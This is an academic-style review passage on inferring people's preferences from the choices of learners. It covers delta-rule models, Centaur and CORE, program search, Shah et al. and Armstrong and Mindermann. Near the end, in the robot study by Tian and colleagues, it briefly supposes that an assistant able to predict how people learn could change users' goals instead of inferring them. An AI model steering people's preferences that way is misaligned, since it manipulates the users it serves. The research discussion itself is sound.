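Small networks are also easier to inspect. In one trained on a monkey's choices, the value of an option that had just gone unrewarded drifted towards the value of the other option. Suppose a listener who learns like this values jazz at 0.6 and folk at 0.4, and hears a jazz record that gives her no reward. With a rate of 0.3, her value for jazz falls to 0.54, whereas the delta rule would lower it to 0.42. However many such records she hears, her value for jazz never falls below her value for folk, so if she went back to folk, that would be weaker evidence that she disliked the jazz records. When Ji-An and colleagues added this drift to a hand-written model, it predicted the monkey's choices almost as well as the network did.

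Hybrid models keep the structure of a value learner and replace parts of it with neural networks. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) replaced each component in turn to find which ones the simple formulas describe badly. They conclude that a successful model needs separate, flexible memory variables that can represent the past in detail, which counts against models that compress past rewards into one running estimate per option. *Interpretable Hybrid Neural-Cognitive Models Discover Cognitive Strategies Underlying Flexible Reversal Learning* supports a similar conclusion, since its most accurate model of humans and other primates replaced the linear value update with a network that also received information about the context.

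### Programs found by automated search

A search can also produce a learning rule as computer code. Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, adapted a tool called FunSearch to do this. As *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (2026) explains, FunSearch keeps a database of programs and picks a few based on their scores and lengths. It shows these in order of score to a language model, which writes a new program. Here, programs score well if they predict choices well. Castro and colleagues ran the search on data from three species performing a classic reward-learning task, and the resulting programs outperformed the best existing cognitive models for each species.

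Other researchers search for equations that describe behaviour. LaFollette, Yuval and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear reinforcement learning in humans*, report that human learning departs from the linear form of the usual rules. SPICE, the method in *Automated Discovery of Sparse and Interpretable Cognitive Equations*, fits a recurrent network to people's behaviour and then derives short equations from the network.

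Code has the advantage that the observer can read how it uses a reward. A line that adds α(r − Q) to a value works for any numerical reward, but a line that strengthens an option if the reward equals 1 and weakens it otherwise would treat a reward of 0.9 as a failure. The two lines might still predict equally well in an experiment where every reward was 0 or 1.

### A language model tuned on psychology experiments

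Networks and programs like these are made for one task at a time. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, wanted a single model for many tasks. They wrote out 160 experiments as text, including the instructions, each participant's choices and the resulting feedback. The dataset, Psych-101, contains about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. They then created a model called Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to predict the choices. Fine-tuning added and adjusted roughly 100 million parameters, or 0.15% of the original number.

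Each model's score is its average negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the model gives the actual choices a higher probability. For participants outside the training data, Centaur scored 0.44 and the hand-written models 0.56, which is like giving each actual choice a probability of 64% instead of 57%. Centaur did better in all but one experiment. But each hand-written model used the same parameters for every participant, whereas Centaur can use a participant's earlier choices to adjust its predictions. Some of the gain may therefore come from adapting to individuals rather than from a better account of learning.

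Centaur also predicted choices in experiments that it had not been trained on. In a version of the two-step task with a new cover story, it scored 0.51, against 0.61 for a hand-written model (lower is better). In a three-option bandit, Centaur scored 0.42 and the hand-written model 0.98. The hand-written model was a weak comparison in the bandit because its parameters came from the two-option horizon task and it did only slightly better than random guessing, which would score 1.10.

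Critics have questioned how far Centaur generalises and what its success means. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested it on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which is not in Psych-101 and requires people to work out a sorting rule that changes without warning. A model built for the test predicted people's choices better than Centaur did. When Centaur generated its own choices, it kept using old rules much more than people do. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that a model this large should be expected to capture statistical regularities in people's responses, and that capturing them explains nothing. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that researchers need to examine the training data carefully before they interpret such results. According to *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026), Centaur has only ever done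 one task, completing stories about people in experiments.

Binz and colleagues had presented Centaur as a step towards a theory of cognition, not as the theory itself. Two of them, Binz and Schulz, have since built CORE, a model that meets part of the criticism (*A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, 2026). It has only 452,608 parameters and consists of layers of memory that store prediction errors and forget at varying rates. They trained it on 7 million choices from 137 experiments in Psych-201. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) introduced this dataset, which has 208,021 participants, as a successor to Psych-101.

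On held-out choices, CORE's average score is 0.44, compared with 0.65 for Centaur. Binz and Schulz don't mention retraining Centaur on the new data, so the difference may partly reflect what each model was trained on. In simulations, CORE reproduced 50 of 67 published effects, including all 11 on exploration and 10 of 11 on reinforcement learning, but only 4 of 6 on planning. Binz and Schulz say that CORE's principles are interpretable but its computations are not. Its prediction errors also concern the text of the experiment, not specifically the reward as in a delta-rule learner.

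### Replacing the reward

The observer can replay a record with one of these models only if the model takes the reward as an input, so that the observer can substitute each candidate's value. The model must also respond to the new value as a person would, even if no participant in the training data received such a reward.

The small networks meet the first condition because reward is one of their inputs, and a program meets it if reward is one of its variables. With Centaur or CORE, the observer has to edit the text, for example by changing "you win 7 points" to "you lose 3 points". This is harder with music, because a transcript may show that a jazz record played but not how much the listener enjoyed it, so the observer would have to add a sentence about that. Centaur's predictions may also reflect what Llama's original training text implied about people's usual tastes. If so, they would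 favour candidates with common tastes, and the observer would count that bias again at every choice. This is less of a problem for CORE, which was trained only on transcripts of experiments.

The second condition is harder to meet. Suppose one model changes a value Q by α(r − Q) and another changes it by α(r² − Q). If every reward r in the training data was 0 or 1, the two models make identical predictions, because squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing. Suppose a learner then presses button A and gets a banana, and an observer wants to know whether the banana is worth 1 or −1 to the learner. The learner's values start at 0, with α = 0.5 and β = 2.

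| Worth of the banana | Probability that she leaves A, first model | Probability that she leaves A, second model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

If she leaves A, the odds that she dislikes bananas are 2.7 to 1 under the first model and 1 to 1 under the second. No test on the original kind of data could have revealed the problem.

Restricting the candidates to familiar rewards doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose a listener has played ten jazz records in a row, and the observer considers the possibility that each was worth 0 to her and folk is worth 1. Few participants in an experiment keep choosing an option that gives no reward, so the training data contain hardly any histories like this one. The model may just predict that someone who has chosen jazz ten times will choose it again. If it gives another jazz play a probability of 0.90 when jazz is worth 1 and 0.85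 when jazz is worth 0, that play changes the odds between the two values by a factor of only 1.06. Using a person's past choices as input can make a model's predictions more accurate but less sensitive to the reward.

The observer may also have to set the scale of the rewards. In a delta-rule learner, β can compensate for any change of scale, but a trained network may have no equivalent parameter. If the network was trained on rewards from 0 to 100, the observer must decide how many points a good jazz record corresponds to, or estimate that number along with the rewards.

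A substitution test would check all this directly:

1. Train the model on people who earned known rewards, leaving out some amounts, such as all losses.
2. Take records from new participants whose outcomes did include those amounts, and label the outcomes only as "apple" or "banana".
3. Replay each record with the true rewards filled in, and check that the model predicts the choices about as well as it did in training.
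4. Replay it with other candidate rewards, and compute the posterior probability of each candidate.
5. Do the same with a delta-rule model and a stationary one, and compare how much probability each gives to the true rewards.

Researchers already have suitable data. In one experiment described earlier, some pairs of symbols offered a win or nothing, and others offered nothing or a loss. Researchers could train a model only on the pairs that offered a win and test it on the pairs that offered a loss. The model would need to reproduce how people respond to avoiding a loss, which a delta rule may not describe accurately.

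The published prediction tests of Centaur, CORE and the small networks used the rewards that participants received. Good scores therefore show that a model predicts well when the reward is known, but not that it can identify an unknown reward.

### Learning biases and rewards together

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment close to a substitution test, using simulated people who plan but don't learn. Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to act as the planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour. They then held the network fixed and searched for the rewards that best explained new behaviour.

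Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that behaviour can't identify a person's reward function without some assumption about how that person chooses actions. A person who always does what is best under one reward function behaves exactly like a person who always does what is worst under its negative. Learner models need a similar assumption about how people learn, since a listener who plays more and more jazz might like it and learn normally, or dislike it and learn to repeat what they dislike.

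Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. One of their methods also requires the observer to know the rewards in some tasks. The observer learns how the person plans from those tasks. The other method instead requires the person to be close to optimal. The observer trains a network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusts the network and its estimate of the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

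The tasks were 14×14 grids with seven rewarding or harmful squares. The 12 simulated people included short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident ones, and half of the 12 also chose noisily. The observer had 8,000 demonstrations, and in the first method it knew the rewards for 7,000 of these. The score is the percentage of the maximum reward that an optimal planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards. The last two columns are for the person who planned perfectly.

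| Observer's planner | Average score, all 12 people | Score, perfect planner | Actions predicted in new grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be optimal | 67% | 87% | 61% |
| Network trained to be Boltzmann-rational | 80% | 74% | 60% |
| Network learned from known rewards | 90% | 87% | 62% |
| Network learned with the rewards, starting near optimal | 86% | 89% | 64% |
| Network learned with the rewards, no starting point | 3% | 3% | 72% |
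| Exact planning formula | 72% | 98% | 26% |

The network that learned without a starting point predicted the perfect planner's actions best but inferred almost nothing about the rewards, while the exact formula inferred the rewards best despite predicting the actions worst. Because the observer could adjust both the planner and the rewards, it could apparently find a combination that fitted the behaviour even though the rewards meant nothing on their own. An observer that trains a learning rule and a reward function together on a listener's choices could likewise predict those choices well while inferring little about the listener's preferences.

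Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning the biases is much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planner with a network. This is true for the six people without noise, where the exact planner always scored higher than the network learned from known rewards. But the exact planner scored lower for five of the six noisy people, and lower on average. Learning the planner from known rewards therefore worked well when the hand-written planner was badly wrong.

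Later work shows why it may help to model a person's biases correctly. *Human irrationality* describes a grid in which a perfectly rational person stays away from a hole whatever the rewards beyond it are worth, so their behaviour never reveals which reward is larger. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which an observer who knows about the optimism can then identify.

### Better predictions or readable parameters

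Shah and colleagues recommend a compromise between learning everything from data and assuming particular biases, and research on choices between gambles supports this. Ho and Griffiths describe a 2015 competition in which models had only 90 pairs of gambles to learn from, and those built by psychologists and economists mostly beat standard machine learning. When trained on over 10,000 pairs, an unconstrained neural network beat every existing theory, but a model that mixed classic theories did as well as the network and reached high accuracy with far less data.

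Parameters with a meaning are easier to check. If an observer infers that a listener has a learning rate of 0.9, a researcher can check whether she really changes her mind after almost every record. Nobody can check a single weight in a network that way. Meaningful parameters don't necessarily carry over to a new task, as the hand-written model's poor score in the three-option bandit shows, but a researcher can at least see which assumption to change. A trained model may transfer no better. *Cross-Centaur* (2026), which uses a person's behaviour in one task to predict her choices in another, improved predictions less for types of task that were missing from its training data. A music service is such a task for a model trained on laboratory experiments.

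Trained models can still help improve hand-written ones. Binz and colleagues asked another language model to suggest how people had chosen between products with several expert ratings. They turned its suggestion into a formula, then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well but the formula did not. Those choices showed that people blended two simple strategies instead of switching between them. The corrected formula scored 71.7 on a measure where lower is better, compared with 181.7 before the correction and 72.5 for Centaur. These people were not learning, but the same procedure could reveal what a delta-rule model leaves out.

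For now, an observer is better off replaying records with a hand-written model that researchers have corrected in this way. The observer could use a small trained network directly if the training rewards covered the range of its candidates and the network had passed a substitution test. Data from Ji-An and colleagues' four-option bandit, with payoffs from 0 to 100, are more promising for training such a network than data from the many experiments that offer only a win or nothing.

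## Fitting the model to people and checking it

A hand-written learner model still needs parameter values, and an observer that guesses them may misjudge how strongly a record supports a preference. For the four presses on the fruit machine, a learning rate α of 0.5 gave odds of about 15 to 1 that the learner likes apples. With the same β of 2, the odds are only about 1.8 to 1 if α is 0.1, and about 130 to 1 if α is 0.9.

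### Estimating how someone learns

The observer can measure α and β in a separate task with known payoffs. For example, a music service could ask a listener to play a short game for points, fit the delta rule to her choices, and use the results to interpret her listening. Alternatively, it could estimate α, β and her tastes together from her listening alone. The game provides more evidence about α and β per choice, but the service has to assume that she learns about music as she learns about points. Joint estimation avoids this assumption, but a slow learner with strong tastes can look like a fast learner with mild ones.

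An estimate at the edge of its allowed range, such as α = 1, is a sign of trouble. Either her choices barely constrain the parameter or the model is wrong. Researchers often fit α and β by starting with a guess and adjusting it until no small change improves the fit. If different starting guesses lead to different estimates, that is also a sign of trouble. Several estimates may fit about equally well, or some of the searches may have stopped before reaching the best fit.

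Zhu and colleagues offer a way to avoid getting stuck. In the weighted sum of past rewards given earlier, each reward's weight is a fixed fraction of the weight on the next newer one. They replace this with a looser requirement, that no weight is negative and older rewards never count for more than newer ones. This makes the problem convex, so any solution that no small change can improve is the best overall. A second search then finds the α and β whose weights come closest to the fitted ones. That search isn't convex, but it is much smaller.

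In the simplest test, with 200 simulated choices between two options, the convex step took about 0.01 seconds when it used only the last five rewards. Repeated searching took about 0.4 seconds. Bayesian sampling, which explores the whole range of α and β, took about 1.4 seconds and was slightly more accurate than the other methods. The only real data came from nine mice. The convex step can also be used to check other methods. No α and β can fit the choices better than its looser weights do, so an ordinary fit that does almost as well must be close to the best possible.

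Zhu and colleagues knew the rewards in all these tests. An observer that doesn't know them could run the convex step once for each candidate reward function. It might also be able to estimate the rewards directly, by treating "got an apple" and "got a banana" as separate signals with their own weights. If the latest apple adds 1 to the log odds of choosing the button that gave it and the latest banana adds 0.25, then an apple is worth four times as much to the learner, provided that α is the same for both. The observer would have to allow negative weights for outcomes the learner dislikes. Nobody seems to have tried this second method.

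### Learning rates in different tasks

Whether a game for points can stand in for music depends on how well learning rates carry over between tasks. Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022), in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, gave 291 people aged 8 to 30 three learning tasks in one session:

- In the butterfly task, participants learned which of two flowers each of four butterflies preferred. The right flower paid 70% of the time and the wrong one 30%.
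- In the box task, one of two boxes held a coin 75% of the time and the other never did. The boxes swapped roles without warning.
- The key task was a version of the working-memory task described earlier, with two to five images in a block and a correct key that always paid.

The researchers compared many models for each task and kept the one that best fitted and reproduced people's behaviour. The table gives the average parameter values. The last row shows the odds that the fruit-machine learner likes apples if the observer uses each task's learning rate for good news and keeps β at 2. The learning rate for bad news doesn't affect these odds, because no fruit in those four presses was worse than she expected.

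| | Butterflies | Boxes | Keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, good news | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| Learning rate, bad news | fixed at 0 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| Decision noise, 1/β | 0.095 | 0.33 | measured differently |
| Forgetting | 0.056 | none | 0.19 |
| Odds for apples | 3.5 to 1 | 65 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |

The parameters varied more between tasks than between people doing the same task, so a published learning rate may reflect the experiment more than the participants.

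Borrowing α and β together from one task is probably safer than taking each from a different task. The product αβ is about 2.3 in both the butterfly task and the box task, and either task's pair gives odds of roughly 600 to 1 for apples. Taking α from the butterfly task and β from the box task gives odds of about 6 to 1, and the reverse gives about 18 billion to 1. The agreement between the two pairs could be a coincidence, and this calculation leaves out the other parameters in both models.

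A parameter could still be useful if people who learn faster than others in one task also do so in another. Eckstein and colleagues found some evidence of this. After they controlled for age, decision noise in the butterfly task weakly predicted decision noise in the box and key tasks (coefficients of 0.28 and 0.19). The learning rate for good news in the butterfly task also weakly predicted the same rate in the other two (0.13 and 0.23). Between the box and key tasks, which had the least in common, neither parameter in one task predicted the same parameter in the other. People with a higher learning rate for bad news in one of these two tasks tended, if anything, to have a lower one in the other.

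Imprecise estimates could have hidden a stronger correlation between people's parameters in different tasks. To check, Eckstein and colleagues simulated people who used the same parameters in every task, then fitted the models to the simulated choices. This time, the estimates of every parameter correlated across tasks. The correlations for real people were significantly lower than the simulated ones for most parameters and pairs of tasks.

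The tasks reward different ways of learning. An error in the key task rules out a key permanently, so participants do better if they learn a lot from it. In the box task, the right box is empty a quarter of the time, and participants who reacted strongly to a miss did worse. The models also separate learning from memory differently. The key-task model has a separate working memory, and people's memory capacity in that model helped predict their learning rate in the butterfly task, whose model has none. The butterfly-task learning rate therefore partly reflects what the key-task model represents as memory. Eckstein and colleagues conclude that we can't measure a person's "intrinsic learning rate".

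Parameters also change when people repeat the same task. The exploration scores in Witte and colleagues' study were not very stable over six weeks. *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters* also found generally poor reliability in a bandit task and a task whose payoffs reversed. An observer should therefore keep updating its estimate of a person's α. If it starts with values from the literature, it should take them from a task whose outcomes are about as reliable, and change about as often, as those the person faces, and give them a wide margin of error.

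### Sharing evidence between people

One person's record is often too short to estimate α well. A hierarchical model treats each person's α as a draw from a distribution for the group, and estimates the group and the individuals together. Suppose one listener's choices alone suggest an α of 0.8 with a standard error of 0.2, while learning rates in the group average 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1. If both distributions are normal, the combined estimate is 0.48. If she makes enough choices to bring the standard error down to 0.05, and they still suggest 0.8, the combined estimate rises to 0.72.

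Hierarchical fitting goes wrong if the group distribution has the wrong shape. In the study by Lefebvre and colleagues, only half of the participants almost ignored bad news, so a single bell curve would pull everyone's estimates towards an average that describes few of them. If individual fits form two clusters but the hierarchical estimates bunch together between them, the observer should model two groups.

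The observer can pool tastes in the same way, but an unusual taste then looks like an estimation error. If most listeners dislike jazz, the model will underestimate how much a newcomer likes it until she has played a lot of it. It may be better to pool the learning parameters and keep a wide prior for tastes.

### Recovering known rewards

Before using the model on people, the observer should test it on simulated learners with known rewards and parameters. It should infer the rewards, α and β from records as short as the real ones. This test shows how accurate the inferences can be when the model is exactly right. On the machine with two identical buttons, an observer that knows the learner's α of 0.5 and β of 2 identifies her favourite fruit 62% of the time after two presses and 69% after four, so the record that gave odds of 15 to 1 was unusually informative.

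The method has failed if the inferred rewards don't follow the true ones, or if the observer is too confident. Of the simulated learners that the observer considers 90% likely to like apples, about 90% should like them. Predicting choices accurately isn't enough to show that the inferred rewards are right. In the most complex simulations by Zhu and colleagues, with ten options and 40 parameters, their method estimated the parameters less accurately than its rivals but predicted choices about as well. They suggest that several sets of parameters can produce the same behaviour.

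If the simulated learners all follow the observer's model, the test shows only that the method works when the model is correct. The observer should also simulate learners who deviate from the model, for example by forgetting options or repeating their choices, and check how much the inferred rewards change.

### Comparing models of the same person

The observer can compare learner models by fitting them to part of the data and predicting the rest. To predict a learner's later choices, the observer has to run each model through everything she did and experienced earlier. If a model fits the early choices well but predicts the later ones badly, it may have too many parameters, or the way she learns may have changed.

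The observer should also simulate each fitted model from the first choice, using the model's own earlier choices as input instead of the person's. A model with a strong choice kernel can predict a jazz fan's next play well when its input includes her previous plays. Without them, it may keep choosing whichever genre it picked first. Eckstein and colleagues chose their models partly by how well simulated participants reproduced real behaviour. An observer could compare how quickly simulated and real learners improve, and how often each group stays with an option after a bad outcome.

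Two models can pass both tests and still imply different rewards. For example, a model that assumes a listener has a strong taste for jazz may predict her plays as well as one that assumes she has a strong habit. The observer therefore needs to test the inferred reward in a different task, preferably one that requires no learning, since learning parameters may not carry over. It could offer someone who has used the fruit machine a choice between an apple and a banana. If the model predicts her presses but not which fruit she takes, the inferred reward is probably wrong.

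### Why behaviour and simplicity are not enough

With these checks, a researcher can only choose between learner models that someone has thought of. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer without this restriction, who must infer both the reward function and the planner from behaviour alone. For a learner, the planner includes her update rule and choice rule.

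Without further assumptions, a person's behaviour is consistent with any reward function. For any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour, such as one that ignores the reward and always behaves that way. The observer also cannot guarantee low regret, because for any policy it follows, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible.

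Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. They then give three explanations that are short but useless. Applied to a listener, they are:

- She wants nothing, and her planner simply produces her behaviour.
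- At every moment she wants exactly what she does, and she does what she wants.
- At every moment she hates exactly what she does, and she always does what she hates most.

Any explanation has to reproduce her behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. These three are almost as short as that description. A sensible explanation also has to specify each of her biases and its strength. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that this makes it longer.

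Even if the observer excludes these three, another explanation fits the choices equally well and is about as simple as the correct one. For a delta-rule learner, we can change the sign of every reward, every starting value and β. Her estimates then change sign too, but βQ doesn't, so every choice probability stays the same. Someone who likes apples and has β = 2 behaves exactly like someone who dislikes apples and has β = −2. Offering them a choice between an apple and a banana doesn't distinguish them, because both would take the apple.

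Researchers exclude the second person by requiring β to be positive. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of rule a normative assumption, because it says what counts as acting sensibly and observation can't establish it. The assumption is small. Psychologists who pay their participants already assume that people would rather have the money. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions will be enough to learn the rest from data. They note that people often agree about what others want, and conclude that people must share some such assumptions.

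One objection is that the same argument would undermine science in general. We could also divide the history of the universe into trivial laws and an enormously detailed starting point, but nobody thinks this prevents us from discovering the laws of physics. Mistakes about preferences have different consequences, however. Either way of dividing the history fits everything that has happened, but an observer that accepts the mirror image of someone's preferences will give bananas to a person who likes apples.

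Another objection is that the length of a program depends on the programming language, and in some languages the sensible explanation would be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and assume a "reasonable" language, in which simple operations such as changing a sign take little code. "Reasonable" has no agreed definition, so this part of their argument is less secure than the result that any reward function can fit.

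Knowing the learning rule would remove much, but not all, of the difficulty. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) assumes that an observer who knows a person's planner and behaviour can deduce her preferences. This assumption fails for some planners. A learner with β = 0 chooses at random regardless of her preferences, and even an ordinary delta-rule learner's choices don't reveal the scale of her rewards.

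### From a wrong model to a wrong reward

No learner model will be exactly right, so it matters how its errors affect the inferred reward. Hong and Bhatia's results, described earlier, are reassuring for typical errors but not for the worst ones. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate have studied which errors are harmful when the demonstrator is stationary. If a person is Boltzmann-rational, a wrong β changes only the scale of the inferred reward, but a wrong discount factor or a wrong model of where actions lead can produce a reward function that favours the wrong behaviour.

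An observer that assumes the wrong learning rate can infer the reverse of a learner's true preference. Suppose a listener has played folk for months and values it at 0.6. She has played one jazz record, starting from an estimate of 0, and her choices imply that she now values jazz at 0.5. If her learning rate is 0.5, the record was worth 1 to her, so she liked it better than folk. An observer that assumes a learning rate of 0.9 will infer that the record was worth only 0.56 and that she prefers folk.

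An observer that can't determine the learning rule should therefore infer the reward under several plausible rules and learning rates. If jazz has the highest inferred reward under all of them, the observer can recommend it with some confidence. If the results differ, the observer can play her another jazz record, which would bring her estimate of jazz closer to its true value to her and make the learning rate matter less.

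### Tests with real learners

The robot study by Tian and colleagues is the closest researchers have come to fitting a learning model to people and then relying on it. In the study, software made a robot arm drift consistently in one direction. The team assumed that people choose roughly the best command given what they currently believe about the robot, and used a neural network to predict how each new movement would change that belief.

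While teaching, the robot exaggerated this drift at first so that people would notice it sooner. Their commands improved, but they didn't feel that they had learned faster or understood the robot better. Nobody can observe a person's beliefs directly, so the researchers measured how far each command was from the best one. The improvement shows that the model was useful for teaching, but not that it described people's beliefs correctly. Tian and colleagues warn that if people also have another bias, such as short-sightedness, the network will adjust the modelled beliefs to compensate. An observer inferring rewards could make the same kind of error.

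They studied changing preferences only in simulation. In one case, a simulated person wanted to reach for a cup in a straight line, but the robot had information that another route was more reliable. It pushed harder at first, then less once the person came to prefer its route. An assistant that can predict how people learn might therefore change someone's goals when it should be inferring them.

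There seems to be no published test that infers the rewards of real people who are still learning and checks the result against known rewards. Such a test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could hide the payoffs in an existing bandit dataset and ask the observer to infer which outcome earned more money. To test it on tastes, they could let people use a fruit machine with real fruit and two identical buttons, and then offer each person a choice of fruit. A stationary observer would predict that choice correctly half the time. An observer with a good learner model should do better. If people learned like the simulated learners above, it would be right about 69% of the time after four presses.
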